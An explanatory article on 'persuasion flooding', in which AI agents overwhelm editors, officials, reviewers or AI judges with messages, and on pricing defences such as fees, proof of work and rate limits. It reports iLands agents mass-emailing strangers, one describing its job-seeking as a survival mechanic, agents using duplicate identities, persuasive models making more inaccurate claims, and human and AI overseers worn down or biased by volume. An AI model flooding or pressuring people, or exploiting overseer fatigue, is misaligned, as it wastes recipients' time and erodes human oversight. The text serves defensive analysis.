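# Charging AI agents to send messages as a defence against persuasion by volume

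## What is persuasion flooding, and why charge for messages?

Persuasion flooding means sending a decision-maker so many messages that their volume, rather than the merit of any one message, sways the decision or prevents it. The recipient, or overseer, may be an editor, a grants officer, a program that screens requests, or any other person or AI system that reads messages to decide, approve or judge something. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, have made flooding cheap because they can research and write a tailored message at almost no cost. One family of defences charges for messages or caps how many can be sent. Researchers proposed several of these for email spam long before AI agents existed.

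### The iLands emails

In September 2026, journalists, academics and lawyers were getting emails from AI agents looking for paid work. The agents ran on iLands, a platform the startup PawLogic had launched in late July. Users create agents that browse the web, offer services and write to people largely on their own. These activities use up an agent's balance of tokens, the platform's unit of account, and the agent goes dormant when its balance runs out. PawLogic's launch statement, *iLands launches* (2026), describes this scarcity as a "natural constraint" on what agents do.

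The sums were small. iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, put 1,000 tokens at roughly $1 of computing in a post that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) reproduced. The platform then had more than 27,000 agents, and each spent an average of about 230 tokens, or 23 cents, a day. A new agent started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, enough for about two to six weeks at that rate. After that, it needed an owner willing to pay or had to seek income, such as by emailing strangers.

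Some of the offers listed in Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) were to fact-check an article for $20, point out small problems in out-of-print maps, and describe what exposed surveillance cameras were showing. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith describes receiving more than a dozen pitches in three days, at around $25 each. Other emails were closer to begging. Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026) quotes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a preteen child. Yun said its token budget drained with every action, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me".

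Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in about a week. Nearly all began with a reference to his research, and most asked for money, as a donation or as pay for work. Tang publicly apologised to him and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The company had added an unsubscribe option and was still reviewing rate limits, stop-contact controls and "cross-agent deduplication", presumably a check for several agents making the same approach to the same person.

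An unsubscribe link helps only those who use it, and only after the first email has arrived. Koebler (2026), in *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are*, reported in December that a reporter who had not opted out was still getting several iLands emails a day. The platform had grown by then, and its home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, listed 77,508 active agents for 23 October.

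These agents already paid to run, though by Tang's account the company was covering much of the cost. Their tokens paid for computing, not for the reader's time, so the price of an email did not depend on how long Sebo would need to read it. The running cost also gave the agents a motive to write, because an agent with a shrinking balance has more reason to ask strangers for money.

It was also a weak deterrent. An agent that spent its whole 23 cents a day on one email offering a $25 service would break even if about one email in 109 led to a sale. If the same money covered ten emails a day, it would need a sale from only about one in 1,090.

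Most of the agents that wrote to Koebler reported no income at all, yet their emails kept arriving. Charging for messages deters senders who stop when sending is unprofitable, but an agent funded by its owner's top-ups or a company's subsidy may keep sending at a loss.

### What the term covers

"Persuasion flooding" is a descriptive label, since the literature has no settled name for the problem. 404 Media's *AI slop is a brute force attack on the algorithms* compares mass-produced AI posts aimed at recommendation algorithms to an attacker trying passwords until one works. Neural Horizons' *The Flood* uses the phrase "DDoS on attention", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send a server so many requests that it can no longer answer anyone. Computer-security researchers use "subscription bombing" for signing a victim's email address up to so many newsletters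 that the real mail gets lost among them. None of these terms refers specifically to flooding an overseer who has a decision to make.

Spam is the nearest established idea. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and publishes lists of its sources, defines it as unsolicited bulk email, and considers cold emailing as businesses now practise it to be spam. As Kgomo points out in *When the Senders Are Machines*, this definition applies whether or not the content sounds useful. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* judged a set of unrequested emails from AI agents by two industry standards. The emails were plainly spam by Spamhaus's definition, but open to argument under guidance from M3AAWG, an industry group against messaging abuse. That guidance concentrates on deceptive practices, such as using lookalike domains or several accounts to get round sending limits.

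Flooding overlaps with spam but differs from it, because flooding depends on how much reaches one overseer. If a planning office invites comments on a building proposal and 10,000 arrive, none of them is spam under Spamhaus's definition, because the office solicited them, but it still cannot read them all. A spammer who sends one email each to a million people has sent bulk mail without flooding anyone. Flooding can therefore happen without anyone planning it, as it apparently did to Sebo, when many agents with different owners chose the same promising recipient.

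A single message can be unwelcome without being part of a flood. The programmer Simon Willison investigated an example, a thank-you email that the computer scientist Rob Pike received from AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Pike was furious, but one email did not overwhelm him. A single message may also persuade through lies or great skill, and charging per message does little to prevent that because the sender pays only once.

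Until recently, a person could write a few careful letters or send the same careless one to thousands, but it was hard to write thousands of careful ones. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, noticed a sharp rise in email that looked as if someone had told an AI system to find 500 people and write each of them a customised message about a new project. DB Pro, a maker of database software, heard from two agents that had picked up a detail about its product in a discussion of more than a thousand comments, read its website and found an address to write to. Both disclosed that they were AI.

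Kgomo received a similar pitch from an iLands agent that signed itself Christopher. The agent argued that the marketing for Kgomo's publishing tool, Caveat, had it competing with the wrong rival, and offered a short memo on what to do about it. Kgomo found the criticism specific enough to be worth disagreeing with. "An irrelevant pitch is cheap to reject", Kgomo writes, but a plausible one has to be thought about. Better messages from many senders would each merit a moment's attention, and together they would take more time than the reader has. Kgomo also notes in the essay that a handful of emails cannot show how many people the agents contacted, or how many of those people were glad to hear from them.

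### Who bears the cost of reading

The sender decides how many messages to send, but the recipient has to spend time reading them. Economists call a cost like this an externality because it falls on someone other than the person who decides how much of the activity takes place.

A little algebra shows why this leads to too many messages. Let *c* be what one more message costs the sender, *p* the chance that it succeeds, *g* the sender's gain if it does, and *r* the cost to the reader of reading it. The sender comes out ahead on another message whenever

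*p* × *g* > *c*.

The reader's cost *r* does not appear. Suppose, using invented but modest numbers, that a message costs 1 cent to send and one in a thousand sells a $25 service. Each message takes a minute to read, and readers' time is worth $30 an hour. A thousand messages cost the sender $10 and bring in $25 on average. Readers spend nearly 17 hours on them, worth $500. The sender has good reason to continue, but the readers lose far more than the sender gains unless the buyer gets something of great value.

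The textbook remedy is to charge the sender about as much as each message costs other people, which here is 50 cents. The sender can then expect to profit from a message only if *p* × *g* > *c* + 50 cents. For a $25 service, that requires a better than roughly one-in-fifty chance of a sale. The charge also gives the sender a reason to choose recipients more carefully, which a simple cap on the number of messages does less directly.

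A recipient can cut *r* to a second or two by deleting pitches at a glance. This works well on crude spam, but badly when the pitches look like messages the recipient is hoping for, because telling them apart takes most of the effort of reading them.

The sum also leaves out the limit on how much an overseer can read. Every overseer has a reading budget, the number of messages it can read with care in a given time. An AI overseer's budget may be much larger than a person's, but each message still uses computation that somebody pays for. Once the budget is used up, every further message either goes unread or displaces another, and the displaced message may have been worth far more than 50 cents of anybody's time. Volume may also distort the judgement of an overseer that can read every message.

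### Four ways to charge

A grants officer at a small foundation might be able to read 50 messages a day with care. A doctoral student sends one message asking whether a project is eligible. The student is a legitimate sender, meaning one whose message the overseer (here the officer) would want to have read, regardless of what it cost to send. Meanwhile, an AI agent sends the officer 1,000 pitches a day for a single applicant. That applicant is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that others can hold accountable for it.

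A fee is a nonrefundable payment for each message. At 10 cents a message, the student pays 10 cents to send one message, and the operator pays $100 a day to send 1,000.

Proof of work requires senders to spend computation instead of money. Before the foundation's mail server accepts a message, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that takes much more computation to solve than to check. If the puzzle takes 20 seconds, the student will barely notice, but the operator's 1,000 daily messages will need about five and a half hours of computing. One ordinary computer can do that, so this puzzle is too easy.

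A rate limit caps how many messages one identity may send in a given time. With a limit of five a day, the student loses nothing and the agent drops from 1,000 pitches to five. But the operator can still send all 1,000 by opening 200 accounts. Accounts or agents that look independent but are controlled by one operator are duplicate identities, and using them is known in computer security as a Sybil attack.

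A stake is a deposit attached to a message. The officer returns it if the message is acceptable, and otherwise the sender forfeits it. With a stake of $1, the student gets the dollar back, while the operator puts down $1,000 a day and stands to lose most of it. But somebody has to judge the messages first, and the officer can read only 50 of the operator's 1,000 messages a day.

The foundation would probably let its existing grantees message it for free. The charge would then apply only to first contact, meaning a message from a sender the recipient has not yet approved. Cold pitches and the student's question would both count as first contact.

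Any such charge has to deter the flooder without deterring legitimate senders. The 10-cent fee seems low enough for legitimate senders, but if the operator stands to win a $50,000 grant, $100 a day is a minor expense. A $5 fee would raise the cost of the flood to $5,000 a day, which would probably end it within the week, but the student would also have to pay $5 to ask a question and might decide not to. A charge can deter the operator and not the student only by making use of some difference between them: the number of messages they send, what they gain from each message, how many accounts they can open, or how likely the officer is to approve of what they wrote.

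Messages from AI agents, like messages from people, can be wanted or unwanted. iLands reports that one of its agents, Pip, wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin in search of work and got a reply and a paid commission. This is the company's own showcase and hardly typical, but it describes a message that its reader turned out to want. A fee high enough to prevent the forty emails to Sebo might have prevented Pip's too.

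Free sending also has drawbacks for legitimate senders. In a survey of 1,009 full-time workers by the company Firmable, just over half said they delete cold outreach without reading it (Rijo, 2026, *52% of professionals delete cold outreach unread, Firmable finds*). For the student, the fair comparison is between a $5 fee with a good chance of an answer and a free email that the officer may never open.

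## How does volume sway or exhaust an overseer?

### Displacement

The student's free email helps only if the grants officer opens it, and that depends on how much else arrives. Let *b* be the officer's reading budget for the day, *h* the number of messages from legitimate senders (honest messages, for short) and *m* the number of flooding messages. Suppose the officer cannot tell them apart and picks what to read at random. Once more messages arrive than the budget covers, the chance that the officer reads any particular honest message is

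*b* / (*h* + *m*).

For example, a foundation's staff might have time to read 60 messages a day and receive 40 honest ones. They can read all 40. If 960 flooding messages arrive as well, each message's chance of being read falls to 60/1,000, or 6%. The staff still read 60 messages, but on average only two or three of them are honest.

| Flooding messages | All messages | Chance that staff read a given honest message |
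|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 20 | 60 | 100% |
| 80 | 120 | 50% |
| 480 | 520 | 12% |
| 960 | 1,000 | 6% |

The first 20 flooding messages displace nothing, but the next 60 halve the student's chance. Cutting the flood from 960 messages to 480 raises that chance only from 6% to 12%, so a charge that deters half of a large flood does little for the student. The charge would have to deter 880 of the 960 messages to restore even a 50% chance.

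Legitimate senders who suspect that nobody is reading their messages also have a reason to write again. If all 40 sent ten copies each, each sender's chance of having at least one copy read would rise to about 36%. But the foundation would then receive 1,360 messages, and anyone who wrote only once would have a 4% chance of being read.

Random reading is a pessimistic assumption, since an officer who can sort messages well will do better than the formula. But the reading budget can shrink. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that must review whatever anyone submits, gives the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the reviewing time each needs and *C* is the total time available. The reading budget *b* is *C* divided by *L*. If the foundation has ten hours a day and a message takes ten minutes, *b* is 60. If messages get longer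 and take 20 minutes, *b* drops to 30 and the student's chance falls from 6% to 3%, although the number of messages has not changed.

Hiring more readers only delays the overload. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. That growth rate is an assumption, but some institutions have seen much sharper jumps. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* that AI-generated replies were flooding US agencies that had asked companies for market research.

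### Fatigue

An overseer may get through every message by giving each one less attention. Naito points to research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Medical-records software logs each alert and the clinician's response, so it provides a well-measured example. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of data from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each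 five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year.

Neither the number of patients and visits nor the time since a new reminder was introduced made a detectable difference. Crowding and repetition within a visit seem to have put clinicians off, rather than a heavy caseload. However, the reminders were not assigned at random, and visits that trigger many of them may differ in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

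*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 81% of physicians felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month and found no significant change in what the physicians prescribed.

People who supervise AI agents face a similar stream of requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that programmers approved 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company also showed 1,053 paid testers a request to run a clearly dangerous command, once in each session, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

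Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automated check, and the early and late rates come from different testers. Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers who had seen few requests still let through about five in six dangerous commands.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over months as they reviewed code written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all, and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's record. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their records than in the first. Over roughly the same period, approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell.

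Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during the period, so their code may have improved, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

Overloaded clinicians dismissed more, whereas the code reviewers approved more. A plausible reason is that tired people choose whichever response takes the least effort. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person approving an agent's steps is usually also trying to get a task done with it, so saying yes lets the work continue. For a grants officer, the easy response is to delete, so a flood of pitches may not help the applicant who sends it, but it could help somebody who wants the officer to ignore other applicants.

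### Apparent consensus

The number of messages can also persuade by itself, because people treat agreement among many others as evidence. Repetition can create some impression of agreement even when no one else has agreed. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues found in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity* (2007) that people who heard one group member repeat an opinion thought it was more widely shared than people who heard it once did. Hearing it from several members had a larger effect.

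Messages also persuade more when their sources seem independent. *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (Harkins and Petty, 1987) describes experiments in which arguments from several people persuaded more than the same arguments from one person. The advantage disappeared when participants learned that the several people had worked as a committee. It is sensible to discount evidence this way, but an overseer can do so only by knowing who is behind the messages, which duplicate identities hide.

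In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives no more than a handful of public comments on an agenda item. This time it received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy tools, and it rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Government Technology published the Los Angeles Times's report on its investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

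The evidence does not fully support that headline. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* adds that the agency contacted about 175 of the apparent senders to check that the comments were theirs. Five replied, and three said they had sent nothing. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, and some residents may have used the software to express their own views.

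Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the consultant who ran the campaign said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. The vote was seven to five, so even a small influence could have decided it, but nobody has shown that the emails did.

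People could flood a public consultation with comments before language models could write them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million in support of repeal, and one college student had produced about 7.7 million against it.

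AI makes this kind of campaign easier to disguise, because every comment can have its own wording. It also makes an honest comment weaker evidence that its writer cares. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* includes public comments on regulations among its 50 examples. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that the effort of commenting was a sign that people cared, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. He has introduced a bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments.

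An overseer could refuse to count. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both handled public comments as federal officials, write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of the arguments should matter instead. Elected boards and newspapers are freer to be impressed by a total, which may be wrong. Reporters wrote that 500,000 people had commented on proposed changes to federal grant rules in 2026. The true number of comments was about 164,000, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). The government's website had asked how many people each submission represented, accepted answers up to 999,999, and added them to the public count. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026.

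### Density of claims

Quantity can also sway people within a single conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also counted the models' 466,769 factual claims and had another model rate the accuracy of each. They checked samples of the counts and ratings against the work of professional fact-checkers.

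Models that made more claims were more persuasive. A prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told it to be persuasive. The evidence prompt also did better than prompts based on storytelling or appeals to moral values. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

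The gain came with a loss of accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

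The falsehoods do not seem to have persuaded people. One group of participants talked to a model explicitly told to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model using the ordinary information prompt. The falsehoods more likely appeared because a model pressed for more facts runs short of true ones.

These comparisons don't show whether the claims themselves persuaded people or merely accompanied something else that did. A later experiment by much of the same team, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to an answer. The researchers set AI systems against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching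 was 4.1 points. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared.

The restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, though, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the proportion of false information they heard.

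The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later. This decline does little to help an overseer who decides on the same day.

### When the overseer is an AI system

An AI overseer may be less prone to fatigue. In Anthropic's test, the automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. But AI systems that judge text have other weaknesses, and being swayed by length is one of the best documented.

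In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles and four models judge the summaries in pairs. When a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer summary 74% of the time, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made all the summaries of an article about the same length, the slightly longer one won 57% of the time. Some of the original preference may have been fair, since a longer summary can hold more of the article.

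In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by pairing answers with versions nearly three times as long, which an unbiased judge should have rated as ties. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers at −0.12. Each score is based on only 50 pairs, and developers have since released newer models.

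Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, vary just as much. In tests on school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was wordy and 50% of the time when it was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B showed the opposite pattern, at 56% for wordy answers and 81% for concise ones. Padding a message may therefore help with one AI overseer and hurt with another.

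Dense information can mislead AI judges much as it does people. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. The models tended to favour the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, they judged correctly more than 65% of the time. When it was wrong in half of the cases, they did little better than guessing.

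An AI overseer might also follow a majority. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested for this with a prompt that shows a judge two answers and adds that 90% of people believe a particular one is better. A judge that changes its verdict because of that line is deferring to a majority it has only been told about. Twenty agents each arguing for the same answer would put a different kind of pressure on the judge, so the test's results may not apply to them. Adding more AI judges may not help either. Soumik cites earlier work in which extra perspectives amplified some biases instead of cancelling them out.

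Finally, a flood can make the input very long. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models make best use of information at the beginning and end of a long input. If an AI overseer reads 1,000 messages at once, most of the honest ones will be in the middle. Newer models may cope better, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) still lists losing track of the task over long contexts among the weaknesses of current systems.

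Order can matter even with two short texts. When Zarei and colleagues made judges choose a winner and then swapped the order of the summaries, up to 53% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the layout. Soumik found almost no such effect, but those judges were comparing identical answers and could declare a tie. Position seems to matter most when a judge must choose between texts of nearly equal quality, as an overseer with a few grants and hundreds of similar pitches must. Letting the judges call a pair equal and having them assess it criterion by criterion cut the disagreement by 44% to 65%.

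### Which routes a charge per message can reach

Displacement depends directly on the number of messages, so a charge that reduces that number will help, provided that it removes most of a large flood. The same is true of fatigue when the overseer has to decide on each message separately. A charge can counter apparent consensus only if every apparent supporter has to send a separate message. It would have done nothing about one submission that claimed to represent 999,999 people.

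A fee per message does little to limit how many claims each message contains. In the experiment that slowed the AI down, the restricted and unrestricted versions averaged 6.4 and 6.5 rounds per conversation, so they would have paid almost the same fees, even though one was about four points more persuasive. Because the fee doesn't depend on a message's length, it also cannot correct an AI judge's bias toward long answers, and it only loosely controls the total length of the input.

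A flat fee per message could encourage longer messages. At 10 cents each, an agent with ten pitches for the same officer could send them separately for a dollar or combine them into one message for 10 cents, and the officer would have just as much to read. Naito proposes pricing submissions by countable features that reflect the work of reviewing them, which would remove the discount for combining pitches. Legitimate senders would also pay more for messages that needed to be long.

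## What did spam research find about pricing email?

Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed proof of work for email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp, so they suggested requiring senders to do a computation instead of paying. Over the next two decades, other researchers worked out how much computation would stop a spammer, and a company tried charging money.

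### How proof of work runs

Everyone in Dwork and Naor's system uses the same type of puzzle. Solving one might take a computer ten seconds, while checking the answer takes a hundredth of a second. Solving many puzzles together must not reduce the work per puzzle, so a thousand answers take about a thousand times as much work as one.

The sender's software takes the message *m*, the time *t* and the destination *d*, and condenses them with a hash function *h*, which turns a text of any length into a short string of bits. It then solves the puzzle *f* for that string:

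*y* = *f*(*h*(*m*, *t*, *d*)).

The sender attaches the answer *y* to the message. The recipient's software checks it and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is too far from the present. Since the destination is part of the puzzle, a sender with a thousand recipients has to solve a thousand puzzles.

The simplest puzzle in the paper is to find a square root modulo a prime. With the prime 23 and the number 13, one answer is 6, because 6² is 36, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Checking an answer takes one multiplication. Finding one for a 1,024-bit prime took roughly a thousand multiplications with the best methods known to Dwork and Naor.

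The proposal already included exemptions. Each user would keep a list of frequent correspondents, who would not have to solve puzzles. Someone sending bulk mail that people wanted, such as a conference's call for papers, could pay a trusted agent to solve the puzzles using a secret shortcut. That payment could go to the recipients.

Adam Back came up with a similar idea independently in 1997 and called it hashcash. It needs no central authority and no secret. As Back (2002) explains in *Hashcash*, it relies on the fact that nobody can predict what a good hash function will produce, so the only practical way to get a particular pattern is to keep trying. For email, it works like this:

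1. The sender's software writes a string containing the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number.
2. It hashes the string. If the result does not begin with enough zeros, it changes the number and tries again.
3. When a string works, the software attaches it to the message.
4. The recipient's software hashes the string once, checks the zeros, the address and the time, and makes sure that nobody has used the same string before.

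Each bit of the hash has an even chance of being zero, so getting *k* zeros at the start takes 2^*k* attempts on average. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts, and each extra zero doubles the work. The recipient still needs only one hash to check the result.

A patient attacker could spend a year solving puzzles dated for the same day and then send everything at once. Back suggested requiring each puzzle to include public information that nobody could have known in advance, such as that week's winning lottery numbers.

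Differences in computing speed were harder to deal with. According to Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), work that took ten seconds on a fast desktop computer could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser. Because memory speeds vary less than processor speeds, researchers designed memory-bound puzzles, in which most of the solving time is spent fetching data from memory. The puzzle in Dwork, Goldberg and Naor's *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (2003) ran only about four times slower on a television set-top box than on a workstation whose processor had 13 times the clock speed.

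### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton asked how much computation per message would stop spam, and whether ordinary people could still send their email if every message required it. They used industry estimates for mid-2004 of about 25 billion legitimate emails and 47 billion spam emails a day, and about 260 million computers on the internet. That meant roughly 100 legitimate emails a day per computer. They exempted mailing lists, which they estimated at 40% of legitimate email, because a list cannot do a separate computation for every subscriber. This left an average of about 60 emails a day per computer.

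They calculated the necessary difficulty in two ways. The first assumed that spammers buy their own computers and stop when spamming no longer pays. A $500 machine that lasted a thousand days cost 50 cents a day. Electricity added 25 cents and the internet connection up to 25 cents, for a total of about $1. A spammer running 100 machines who wanted to earn $100 a day would need another $1 from each, so every machine had to bring in $2 a day.

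How many emails a machine must send to earn $2 a day depends on what advertisers pay. The going rate was about 0.005 cents per email, at which a machine would have to send 40,000 a day. But spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if puzzles made spam scarcer. About 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale, so at 0.1 cents per email, an advertiser would pay $33.33 per sale. Advertisers selling mortgage leads worth $50 or mobile-phone contracts worth $85 could afford that. At that price, a machine could earn $2 by sending 2,000 emails. A day has 86,400 seconds, so limiting a machine to 2,000 emails a day requires a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds.

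The second calculation assumed that spammers use other people's computers. Many already did, by infecting them with viruses, and a hijacked machine solving puzzles in the background would be hard to notice. One virus, MyDoom, had infected one in 85 customers at a large British internet provider, a rate that would mean about three million machines worldwide. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day, each hijacked machine could send no more than 250 a day. Each puzzle would therefore have to take 346 seconds, nearly six minutes.

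Both limits are well above 60 emails a day, but many people send more than the average. The researchers looked at one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of the British provider, after removing those with viruses, a spammer's intrusion or faulty settings. Of these customers, 93.5% had sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few had sent far more.

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
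|---|---|---|
| Most emails per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Work per email | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin above the average sender | about 8 times | about 4 times |
| Customers who sent more than that margin allows | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Most emails per machine per hour | 83 | 11 |
| Users inconvenienced by the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

In the first column, the limit of 2,000 is 33 times the average, but spammers would buy fast machines while most people keep the ones they have. Even with a memory-bound puzzle, the slowest computers would take four times as long as the fast ones, which reduces the margin to about eight. The 0.62% are therefore the customers who sent more than 480 emails that day, rather than 2,000, and the 1.56% are those who sent more than 240. Hijacked machines need no such correction because they are a mixture of fast and slow.

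The hourly limits are the daily ones divided by 24. More people exceed them because many in 2004 switched on a computer shortly before writing, whereas a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night. The paper lists the hourly limits and their percentages in opposite orders, but the 13% must belong to the stricter limit.

Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was not viable. If those customers were typical, 1.56% would mean about four million of the world's 260 million computers, four times the number of hijacked ones. Some of them would have belonged to mailing lists, which were supposed to be exempt. The hourly figures probably overstate the harm, since software could work through a queue of puzzles and send the emails late.

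On the other hand, the figure of a million hijacked machines may have been too low. With the three million suggested by the MyDoom worm, the limit would drop to about 83 emails a day, barely more than an average computer sent.

### Sparing legitimate senders

The calculation applies to a scheme that charges everyone the same for every message. Three proposals were meant to reduce the work required of legitimate senders.

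An existing scheme called CAMRAM required puzzles only for first contact, and Back objected that the calculation ignored this. In *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), a reply to Back on a cryptography mailing list, Laurie accepted that this might change the calculation but said it would "introduce lots of complications". The change could be large. If one in 20 of an average computer's 60 daily emails went to a stranger, only three would need puzzles, and even the strict limit of 250 a day would be 83 times what that computer needed. Spammers would benefit much less, since they write almost entirely to strangers. But the recipient's software would have to verify that a familiar address was genuine, and a spammer who controlled someone's computer could write to that person's friends without solving any puzzles.

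Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, proposed basing the computation required to send an email on the sender's reputation. An unknown sender, or one recently caught sending spam, would have to do 350 seconds of computation per email, and everyone else ten seconds. Newcomers would start at 350 seconds because more than 95% of email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious. The requirement would fall after 14 emails without any detected spam.

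In a simulation of the scheme, the filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email. Spammers did an average of 349 seconds of work per message, and legitimate senders did 52. Most of those 52 seconds came from the filter's mistakes. Each wrongly flagged email increases the work required for the sender's next 14 emails, so a sender who never sends spam still has to do the extra work for about 13% of their emails.

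A commentary on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, objected that spammers would adapt by searching their large reserves of hijacked computers for ones with good reputations. In Liu and Camp's model this would gain them little, because a filter that accurate would usually catch the first spam email and raise the price for the next. The computer's owner would then face the high price too, and the commentary predicted that complaints from such people would be enough to make the scheme fail. It also reported that Dwork, when asked, had agreed that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable.

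Gardner-Stephen (2018), in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical POW Exchange*, dispensed with reputations and required puzzles only for messages that a filter suspected of being spam. The advantage this gives legitimate senders is a ratio:

share of spam that the filter flags ÷ share of legitimate email that it flags.

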